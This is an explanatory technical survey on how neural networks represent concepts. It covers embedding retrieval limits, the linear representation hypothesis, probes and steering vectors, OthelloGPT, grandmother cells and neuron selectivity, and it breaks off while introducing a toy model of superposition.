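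Kuratov and colleagues found that these vectors lack the orderly geometry of word vectors. They trained several vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starting points. The cosine between two such vectors was almost never above 0.8, and often no higher than between vectors for different texts. The model also made errors at points on the straight line between two vectors for the same text, in every case they examined. A vector that makes a model recite a chapter about gorillas may therefore be far from the vector for *gorilla*, and it is unclear whether the model could use it to answer questions about the chapter.

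The method doesn't save space, because the vector takes up more room than the text it reproduces. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, and the text stored as an ordinary file would take up about 80% of that. The experiment does show that a single input can control a very long output if a lengthy search finds the right numbers. Networks that compress text into vectors in one pass, without a separate search for each text, can generally store no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss.

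### What ordinary text embeddings keep

Many search systems use text embeddings, in which an encoder network turns a whole passage into one vector. The encoder is trained to give passages on similar subjects similar vectors. Although this training doesn't require the vectors to preserve exact wording, they can still retain much of it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings. Their program guessed a text, then corrected it several times by comparing the embedding of each guess with the target embedding. The passages were short, so this doesn't show that an embedding preserves the wording of a whole page.

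Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, works out what simpler embeddings preserve. He assumes that every document is a mixture of *K* topics, that each topic has its own word probabilities, and that the author picks each word at random from the mixture. Subtracting 1 from every cell in the table of co-occurrence ratios then leaves only *K* − 1 independent patterns. With 50 topics, 49 numbers per word are enough to reproduce the table exactly.

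In this model, the average of a document's word vectors determines its mixture of topics, but most other information is lost. Two words get identical vectors if they occur in the same proportions across topics. For example, *hot* and *cold* would have identical vectors if both were twice as common in texts about weather as in texts about cooking, and equally rare elsewhere. Averaging also discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Freyaldenhoven proves that word2vec recovers the same geometry with some distortion. Modern encoders are sensitive to word order and keep more information, as the recovered passages show. But his result explains how a vector with a thousand numbers can hold much less than its size allows.

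### Sets of documents that no search can return

An embedding search turns a query into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents such a search can return.

Four documents in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Each describes one person's tastes:

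| Document | Vector |
|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 1) |
| Cara | (−1, 0) |
| Dan | (0, −1) |

Suppose only Ann and Ben like apples. The query vector (0.7, 0.7) gives them both a score of 0.7 and gives Cara and Dan −0.7, so the search returns the right pair. Now suppose only Ann and Cara like chess. Whatever the query vector is, Ann's score is the negative of Cara's, so at least one of them scores zero or less. Ben's score is likewise the negative of Dan's, so at least one of them scores zero or more. Ann and Cara can therefore never both outscore Ben and Dan. However it encodes queries, the search can return only four of the six possible pairs.

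Moving the documents around the circle doesn't help, because lines joining opposite documents always cross. Adding a third dimension helps because the four vectors can then be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where a query vector halfway between any two documents returns that pair.

For larger collections, Weller and colleagues prove a general bound. Suppose that a search must be able to return every possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, and that the right documents must always outscore the others by at least 2γ. The vectors then need a number of dimensions *d* of at least

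*d* ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof uses a packing argument. Two queries that return different sets of documents must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* such balls. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, returning every possible set of 10 documents requires at least 52 dimensions. The minimum rises to 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in the research the paper cites have about 4,096 dimensions.

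They then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two right answers, and together the questions cover nearly every pair of people from a group of 46. The embedding models they tested struggled to include even 20% of the right people in their top 100 results. Keyword search scored almost perfectly, but on a smaller version of the test its score fell by nearly 90% when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 relevant descriptions and all the questions together, answered every question correctly.

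### Whether dimensions are the real obstacle

The bound cannot explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, with no text to encode, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs among the 46 people. Yet on a version of the test with only those 46 descriptions, the best embedding model's top two results included less than 60% of the right answers.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. If any gap between the scores of right and wrong documents is acceptable, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, or five for pairs (*k* = 2). But the gap may be too small to use in practice. For pairs among 50,000 documents, the known construction guarantees a gap of only about 10^−20, which rounding to 16-bit numbers would erase.

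Bangachev and colleagues prove that the best possible gap requires a number of dimensions proportional to *k* × log(*n*/*k*). The requirement grows much faster with *k*, the number of relevant documents, than with *n*, the size of the collection. For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion raises it by only about half. They also found that vectors succeeded in far fewer dimensions when trained with a different loss function from the one Weller's group used. Weller's group extrapolated from small experiments to estimate how many documents a given dimension can handle, and those estimates are therefore probably too low.

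In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the difficulty lies in producing the query vector. They kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that separated the relevant documents from the others as well as possible. Searches with these vectors retrieved over 95% of the relevant documents on nearly every dataset. The clear exception was a collection with a median of 529 relevant documents per query, which fits the theory. Trained encoders, which must compute the vector from the query's text, rarely retrieved more than 50% of the relevant documents and often retrieved less than 25%.

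On LIMIT, an encoder with 2,560 dimensions learned the training queries perfectly but found 6.8% of the right answers to new queries, even though all 46 people had appeared in training. A model that keeps a separate vector for each token found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which changing one word of a query can completely change the right answers. A small network could solve this task perfectly, but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

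The high scores of the calculated vectors are weaker evidence about meaning than they may seem. With thousands of dimensions, a suitable query vector probably exists for almost any small set of documents, including one picked at random. The scores therefore show that a query vector can separate the right documents from the rest, but not that the document vectors contain whatever makes a document relevant. As in the experiment with stored texts, a search can find suitable vectors that an encoder may not be able to produce.

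### Several meanings in one static vector

Co-occurrence determines how a static vector combines a word's meanings, such as *may* the month and *may* the verb. Karkada and colleagues converted their Wikipedia text to lower case, so capital letters could not separate the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the occurrences are the month, which appears near *june* nine times as often as chance, and the rest are the verb, which appears near it exactly as often as chance. The ratio for the word as a whole is then

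¼ × 9 + ¾ × 1 = 3

The same weights apply to every other neighbour. Dot products in Freyaldenhoven's embedding equal these ratios minus 1, so the vector for *may* is exactly a quarter of the month's vector plus three quarters of the verb's.

Word2vec uses logarithms, so this holds only approximately. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, but averaging the logarithms of 9 and 1 with the same weights gives 0.55. The rarer meaning therefore has twice the influence on this entry that its share of the text would give it. In 2018, Arora and colleagues tested the general idea by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones. The vector of a merged word was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors.

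An average loses information, because a word with only one meaning that appeared near *june* three times as often as chance would have the same ratio as *may*. A vector can more easily hold several attributes of a single meaning. In a model by Karkada and colleagues, words have a season as well as yes-or-no attributes such as royalty, and the two kinds occupy perpendicular sets of coordinates, so a word can be both wintry and royal without either property weakening the other. The two meanings of *may*, however, call for different values in the same coordinates, and the average may fit neither. The average pulls *may* away from its place in the circle of months, so Karkada and colleagues left the word out when they calculated the circle's axes.

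### How context separates the meanings

A language model can move *May* back towards its place in the circle of months if the prompt makes clear that the month is meant. In Gemma 2 2B, putting "The month of the year is" before the name was enough. When the prompt was only the name, *May* stayed out of place in every layer, so the correction depends on the preceding words. This evidence comes from one word in one small model.

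Context can also add information that has little to do with meaning. Gemma processes years one digit at a time, and Karkada and colleagues found that its hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because the years end in the same digits.

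## Does each concept have its own direction?

A single hidden state can hold both the century of a year and its last digit, and later layers must be able to separate the two. In the simplest arrangement, each concept would have its own direction. The farther a hidden state extended along that direction, the more strongly the concept would be present, and moving the hidden state along it would change only that concept.

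The idea that concepts have their own directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised the term in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers that used it that year and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak form is that some are. One counterexample refutes the strong form and one clear example is enough to establish the weak form, so most of the research is about which concepts have directions and what it takes to show this. Early results varied widely, with GloVe vectors answering about 75% of the questions in one analogy test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

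### Three tests for a direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three things that researchers had meant by "linear":

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*, all differ by a step in the same direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can measure the concept.
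- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output.

An invented model with only four tokens passes all three tests. *Roi* and *reine* are French for *king* and *queen*.

| Token | Output vector |
|---|---|
| king | (−0.5, 0) |
| queen | (0.5, −1) |
| roi | (−0.5, 1) |
| reine | (0.5, 0) |

The step from *king* to *queen* is (1, −1), and so is the step from *roi* to *reine*. The dot product of a hidden state with (1, −1) equals the score of *queen* minus the score of *king*, so it measures gender. The step from English to French is (0, 1), so the second number of the hidden state measures language. Adding (2, 0) to a hidden state raises the gender score by 2 and leaves the language score unchanged.

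The vector that measures gender is not the best one for changing it. Adding (1, −1) also raises the gender score by 2, but it lowers the language score by 1, so the output would become more feminine but less French.

The steps between pairs must also point the same way, not just lie along the same line. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) illustrates this with shapes and colours. Suppose the step from circle to square is (1, 0) for red shapes and (−1, 0) for blue shapes. Adding (1, 0) then turns a red circle into a red square but moves a blue circle away from the blue square. Similarly, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a probe can separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

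### Computing a direction

In a real model, researchers have to estimate the direction from examples. The simplest method is the difference of means, in which they average the hidden states that have the concept, average those that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. For the invented model, take three pairs of prompts that differ only in gender:

| Language of prompt | Masculine version | Feminine version |
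|---|---|---|
| English | (−3, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Mixed | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| French | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Average | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The difference of means is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). Adding it to any masculine hidden state gives exactly its feminine counterpart.

However, this direction is a mediocre measure of gender. The masculine prompts have values of −3, −1 and 1 along it, and the feminine prompts have values of −1, 1 and 3. A cut-off at 0 misclassifies two of the six prompts because language also affects the first number. A trained probe can find the weights (1, −1), which cancel out the effect of language and give −1 for every masculine prompt and 1 for every feminine one.

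### The causal inner product

The cosine between the gender step (1, −1) and the language step (0, 1) is −0.71, but this doesn't show that the model treats French as masculine, because the angle depends on the choice of coordinates. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and all the final hidden states by the transpose of its inverse leaves every probability unchanged, even though it can completely change the angles between output vectors.

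Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with one that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other, as gender and language can. They call it the causal inner product, and Park and colleagues estimate it as

⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *b*

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their numbers vary together across the vocabulary. For the four tokens above, *C*⁻¹ has the rows (8, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by the gender step (1, −1) gives (4, 0), whose dot product with the language step is 0.

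The vector (4, 0) also points the same way as (2, 0), which changed gender without affecting language. The matrix therefore converts a vector that measures a concept into one that changes it, which is how Park and colleagues connect the three tests. In Llama 2, they found directions for concepts including gender, language, plurality and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for the relation between parts and wholes.

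The right angles themselves are weak evidence for directions. An informal critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that they turn up "practically everywhere", including where the theory predicts they shouldn't. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The steps between matched pairs are more parallel than those between random pairs, which is better evidence.

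The method also requires pairs of single tokens that differ in only one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that truthfulness has no such pair, and that one pair can differ in several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

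A more serious restriction is that the theory covers only the last layer. It relies on the dot products between the final hidden state and the output vectors, and no such formula connects a middle layer to the output. Yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually get the clearest results in the middle layers, a mismatch nobody has explained well. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as flattery and truthfulness worked best at layer 15.

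### The controls a probe needs

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the concept. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tests whether one direction separates reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B. It uses 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions, with hidden states of 1,024 numbers each.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on random labels | 48.75% |
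| Length of the prompt | 64.75% |
| Word frequencies in the prompt | 96.00% |
| One direction (difference of means) | 99.75% |
| Probe using all 1,024 numbers | 99.75% |

A probe with 1,024 weights can fit almost any labelling of 400 examples, so researchers have to test it on examples it hasn't seen. They can check this procedure by training a probe on random labels. Its accuracy on unseen examples should fall to chance, as it did here.

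The other rows report tests of simpler explanations. In an earlier version of the dataset, the mathematics problems were longer, and length alone distinguished the two groups of tasks with about 96.5% accuracy. Matching the lengths mostly solved that problem, but word frequencies still distinguish the groups almost as well as the hidden states do. The direction may therefore reflect the difference in vocabulary between mathematics and trivia rather than the difference between reasoning and recall, so Nabi claims only that it separates the two groups of tasks.

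Two more controls would be useful. The first is to measure the separation along random directions, which would show how much of it almost any direction could reveal. The second is to add the vector to the hidden states and compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length, which would show whether the model uses the direction. Without the second control, the experiment shows at most that the distinction can be read from the hidden states.

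### Black and white, or mine and yours

The board game Othello provides the best-known example of a concept that seemed to have no direction until researchers defined it differently. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given a description of the board. Linear probes were poor at identifying the colour of the disc on each square from the network's hidden states, but non-linear probes did well, so the network appeared to store the board in a non-linear form.

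In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels for each square. They replaced black, white and empty with "mine" (a disc belonging to the player about to move), "yours" (a disc belonging to the opponent) and empty.

| Probe | Accuracy, from worst to best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 33.9% to 37.0% |
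| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate, so the linear colour probe was only moderately better than guessing. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

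Once you know whose turn it is, calling a disc "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as calling it "black" or "white", but a linear probe cannot convert one label into the other. Let one number be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when their product is 1. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives the right answer in all four cases, though a non-linear probe can learn the product.

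Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding a vector to the hidden states, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the network made an average of 2.72 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced this average to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

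The board directions are only part of how the network chooses moves. Late in the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, perhaps because the network also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty.

### The strongest cases in language models

Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions in language models for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness and political leaning. The most convincing cases combine a probe with an intervention, as the Othello study did.

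Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors in 2025 to represent character traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They computed each vector as a difference of means, subtracting a model's average hidden state in answers without the trait from its average in answers with it. Adding the vector to the model's hidden states brings out the trait in new answers, and measuring hidden states along it helps detect shifts in the model's character.

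Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues examined categories such as "part of Japan" and "baseball player" in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They learned a linear map from a member's hidden state to its category's hidden state, then inverted it to get a direction for each category. They tested these directions on branches of the hierarchy they had left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

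To test the directions causally, they edited the hidden states. For the prompt "Paris is part of", for instance, they would subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. An edit succeeded if the new category became more probable than the old one. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Domain | Correct category identified | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
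| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

The edit changed the model's answer for Hank Aaron from baseball to soccer, but its answer for LeBron James stayed basketball when it should have changed to tennis. The gap between the two columns is especially large for organisations, so a direction that identifies a category well may still fail to change the model's answer. Sakata and colleagues used only facts that the model already answered correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures.

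Each category had its own direction, but the whole hierarchy took up about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. These dimensions also tended to differ between domains. "Linear" here refers to a large family of directions, and no single direction represents category membership in general.

### Circles, spirals and onions

The circle of months is one of the main counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cites this as evidence against a strict version. The co-occurrence of words in text can explain the circle of months.

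If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, no fixed vector can represent "one month later", because the step changes from month to month. On a circle of radius 1 with January at (1, 0), the step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is (0.13, −0.5). These steps are exact opposites, like the steps for red and blue shapes. A rotation of 30 degrees, however, moves every month to the next one.

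Each month on the circle has its own direction. An arrow from the centre of the circle towards June has a larger dot product with June than with any other month, so a probe can pick June out. The circle therefore counts against the hypothesis that each concept has its own direction only if the concept is the position in the year, rather than a single month such as June.

Lee and colleagues also list spirals. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions as a spiral. A simple spiral might combine a height that grows with the number and a circle that repeats every ten numbers. The numbers 14 and 24 would be at the same point on the circle but at different heights. A single direction can represent the height but not the position around the circle.

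In the clearest exception, Csordás and colleagues found that a GRU, a type of recurrent network, encoded a token's position in a sequence by magnitude rather than direction. In a two-dimensional version, first tokens might lie on a circle of radius 4, second tokens on one of radius 2 and third tokens on one of radius 1, with the angle identifying the token. No single direction corresponds to distance from the centre, because moving right takes a point on the right-hand side of a circle outwards but one on the left-hand side inwards. This result refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but current language models use transformers, which are a different kind of network.

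### When steering works

Steering can be unreliable even for concepts that a probe reads well. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, he recorded the hidden states at layer 13 for 250 questions, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other answer. He used the difference between the two means as the steering vector and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering affected some behaviours strongly and others hardly at all, and on some questions it made the matching answer less likely.

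One predictor of success was how well the individual steps agreed. The steering vector is the average of the steps from the non-matching to the matching answer, and an average can hide a lot of disagreement. In these invented examples, each behaviour has two questions:

| Steps for the two questions | Steering vector | Cosine of each step with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 and 0.95 |
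| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 and 0.32 |
| (3, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and −1 |

In the first row, the vector is close to the change required for each question. In the second, it leaves out most of that change, and in the third, it points the wrong way for the second question. Across the 36 behaviours, when the average cosine was higher, steering tended to have a larger effect and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

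The other predictor was how far apart the two groups of hidden states were along the steering vector. Braun measured this as

*d*′ = distance between the two averages / √(average of the two variances)

For the earlier masculine and feminine prompts, the averages are 2 apart along the difference of means and each variance is 8/3, so *d*′ is about 1.2. Behaviours with a higher *d*′ were easier to steer. *d*′ and the agreement between steps were correlated, but they measure different things. In the gender example, the steps agree perfectly even though the groups overlap.

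Even when adding the difference of means did not reliably produce a behaviour, other linear classifiers could separate the two kinds of answers with little overlap. Braun's explanation is that a single line poorly approximates how the model represents such behaviours. Another possibility is that some sets of questions mix several behaviours, each with its own direction. The steps would then point in different directions even if the linear hypothesis held for each behaviour.

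There was also no single correct vector for each behaviour. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and usually on the same behaviours. All these findings are correlations from one model and one type of question. They are still useful because researchers can calculate both predictors before they try to steer.

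### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues argued that researchers often use the hypothesis in a form that no experiment could refute. The circles and onions contradict the strong form, but most papers rely on the weak form, which says only that some concepts have their own directions. Its defenders can always say that a concept that failed the test wasn't one of them. This defense is tempting because a concept that fails may pass once it is defined differently, as in Othello. Many papers don't test the hypothesis at all and cite it only to justify using probes or sparse autoencoders, which assume that features are directions.

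Their remedy is to make each claim about one model, one layer, one definition of the feature and one dataset. A feature counts as linearly represented there if some matrix *W* and offset *b* satisfy

average over the dataset of loss(*W* × hidden state + *b*, correct value) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the largest error that the researcher will accept, chosen in advance. This covers only whether the information is readable. A separate claim, that the model uses the representation, requires an intervention that changes the output as predicted.

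A vector from one version of a model may be a poor guide to another version, so naming the exact version matters. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further in mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. In the second version, a direction still separated the reasoning problems from the factual questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine with the corresponding direction in the original model was only 0.45.

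*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim must also specify which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. Such changes affect probes and steering vectors differently. If we double the first number of every hidden state in the four-token model, the steering vector (2, 0) becomes (4, 0), but the probe (1, −1) has to become (0.5, −1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them falls from 0.71 to 0.45, although the model behaves as before once we adjust its output vectors to match. The paper concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another.

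Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, show how broadly the term can be used. They model negation as a rotation of a sentence's embedding and present their results as support for the hypothesis, although their "lines" are arcs on a sphere. The predicted embeddings of negated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.788 with the real ones. A sentence and its negation often have similar embeddings, so this score alone doesn't show how much the rotation contributes.

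Researchers disagree most about the circle of months. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample because no single direction captures it. Yao and colleagues reply that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, and a circle fits in a plane. The proposed definition doesn't resolve the disagreement, because *W* can have any number of rows. With one row per month, *W* identifies all twelve months correctly, so the feature passes. If the feature is instead a single number from 0 for January to 11 for December, no weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates can reproduce it, so the same twelve points fail when *ε* is small enough.

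## Do single neurons stand for single concepts?

The direction for a concept could run along a single coordinate of a vector. One unit would then track the concept by itself. Researchers often call units "neurons", and the idea that one neuron might stand for one concept comes from brain research.

### Grandmother cells

Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin of MIT told his students about a fictitious neurosurgeon who had found cells that respond only to a person's mother. As *Discover* (2009) retells the story, the surgeon removes these cells from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed character in a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then looks for grandmother cells. Lettvin was joking, but Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, he suggested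 that "gnostic" cells, or groups of cells, respond to complex stimuli and code categories of objects.

In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. One neuron responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and also to her written name. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that such neurons responded, on average, to 1–3% of the pictures shown. Their activity revealed who was in a picture but generally not which picture of that person it was.

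These neurons are very selective, but they don't match concepts exactly. The Aniston neuron didn't respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Patients also see a limited number of pictures, so a neuron that responds to only one in a hundred may also respond to things the patient wasn't shown. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 neurons responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name of what it showed.

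Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, cite an estimate, which allows for this limited sampling, that each familiar object may activate about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe. That is about two million of the billion neurons there, and each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 different objects. *The Value of Failure in Science* cites a report that Quian Quiroga himself does not regard the neurons he studied as grandmother cells, at least in the original sense.

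### The dispute over local coding

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that his colleagues had abandoned the idea of grandmother cells too soon. In his view, a neuron can respond to several things and still code for only one. He pointed to a model of reading that has one unit for each word. The input *blur* strongly activates its own unit and weakly activates the unit for *blue*, because the two words share letters. The *blue* unit still stands only for *blue*, and a neuron's response to Lisa Kudrow might be a similar side effect.

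Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers confuses activity with knowledge. Removing the unit for *time* from the reading model stops it from recognising *time* as a word, so its knowledge of the word is local. A recording shows only activity, and both local and distributed knowledge can produce activity in many neurons. They also reject his suggestion that the 50 to 150 objects per neuron might all be the same person. That figure comes from an estimate that a neuron responds to at least 0.2% of distinct things. If that were only one thing, there could be at most 500 things to recognise.

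Their deeper objection is that nobody has said what counts as one thing. They use the example of a slice of toast that Bowers ate one morning. He had never seen that slice before, so he must have recognised it through experience with other toast. If one neuron stands for toast in general, it cannot distinguish buttered toast from burnt toast, and any division of toast into kinds, however fine, will miss some distinction that matters. If every slice he has ever seen has its own neuron, recognising a new slice depends on many of those neurons together, so the representation is no longer local.

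Bowers replies in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory was only ever meant to cover familiar items. This answers the objection about an unfamiliar slice of toast, but it leaves open how specific the brain's concepts of toast should be. Whether a unit counts as "local" also depends on which items we take it to represent. The reading model's letter units are local for letters, since each stands for one letter, but distributed for words, since several of them together represent a word.

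*grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) notes that there are no reports of patients who can no longer recognise one particular face but recognise everything else. This is weak evidence against dedicated neurons, because most local theories assume many copies of each one, and brain damage is unlikely to destroy all the copies for one face and nothing else. The surgeon in Lettvin's story, for example, had to remove several thousand cells.

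### Three questions about a unit

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network on any input they like, and they can switch units off. This makes it possible to separate three questions:

1. Is the unit active only for the concept?
2. Is it active for every instance of the concept?
3. Does removing the unit remove the concept?

The answers can differ. Suppose a network sees 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show dogs:

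| Unit | Active for dogs | Active for other pictures | Effect of removal on recognising dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy dogs | 5 of 100 | 0 of 900 | small |
| Fur | 100 of 100 | 300 of 900 | large |
| Dog, first copy | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | none while the second copy remains |
| Dog, second copy | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | none while the first copy remains |

Removing the fur unit does the most harm, though that unit isn't specific to dogs. The two perfect dog units appear useless if an experimenter removes only one at a time.

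### Selective units and what happens without them

The best-known selective unit in a language model is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of review text and found that one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) explains how to find such a unit by plotting the outputs of the hidden units and looking for one whose values fall into two groups. Fixing the unit's output at +1 or −1 makes the network write positive or negative text, though this doesn't rule out that other units also carry sentiment.

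In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a pair of networks that compares pictures with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Like the Halle Berry neuron, it responded to both pictures and writing, but spiders and Spider-Man are different concepts.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They worked with networks that classify images, and measured each unit's selectivity as

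selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)

where *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. The measure addresses only the first question, since the unit for snowy dogs would get a perfect 1 while missing 95% of dogs.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated the units by fixing each one's activation at zero, and measured its importance by how much the network's error rose. The correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that selectivity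 is a poor guide to importance and may even be harmful.

Later work weakened this conclusion. Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing all accuracy on one lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units are important for particular classes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) summarises evidence that losses in some classes can also coincide with gains in others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

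*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also warns that removing single units can mislead when other units do the same job, and notes that removing many units cumulatively had suggested that selectivity is beneficial. The 2023 study found that removing selective units did more damage early in training than later. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, such as dogs, and not for features such as fur.

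### Why most units respond to unrelated things

Neurons that represent a single concept as clearly as the sentiment neuron are rare in large language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The distributed codes that Hinton and colleagues described can make neurons polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions for all its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* examines another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular.

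The toy network receives a list *x* of *n* features. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

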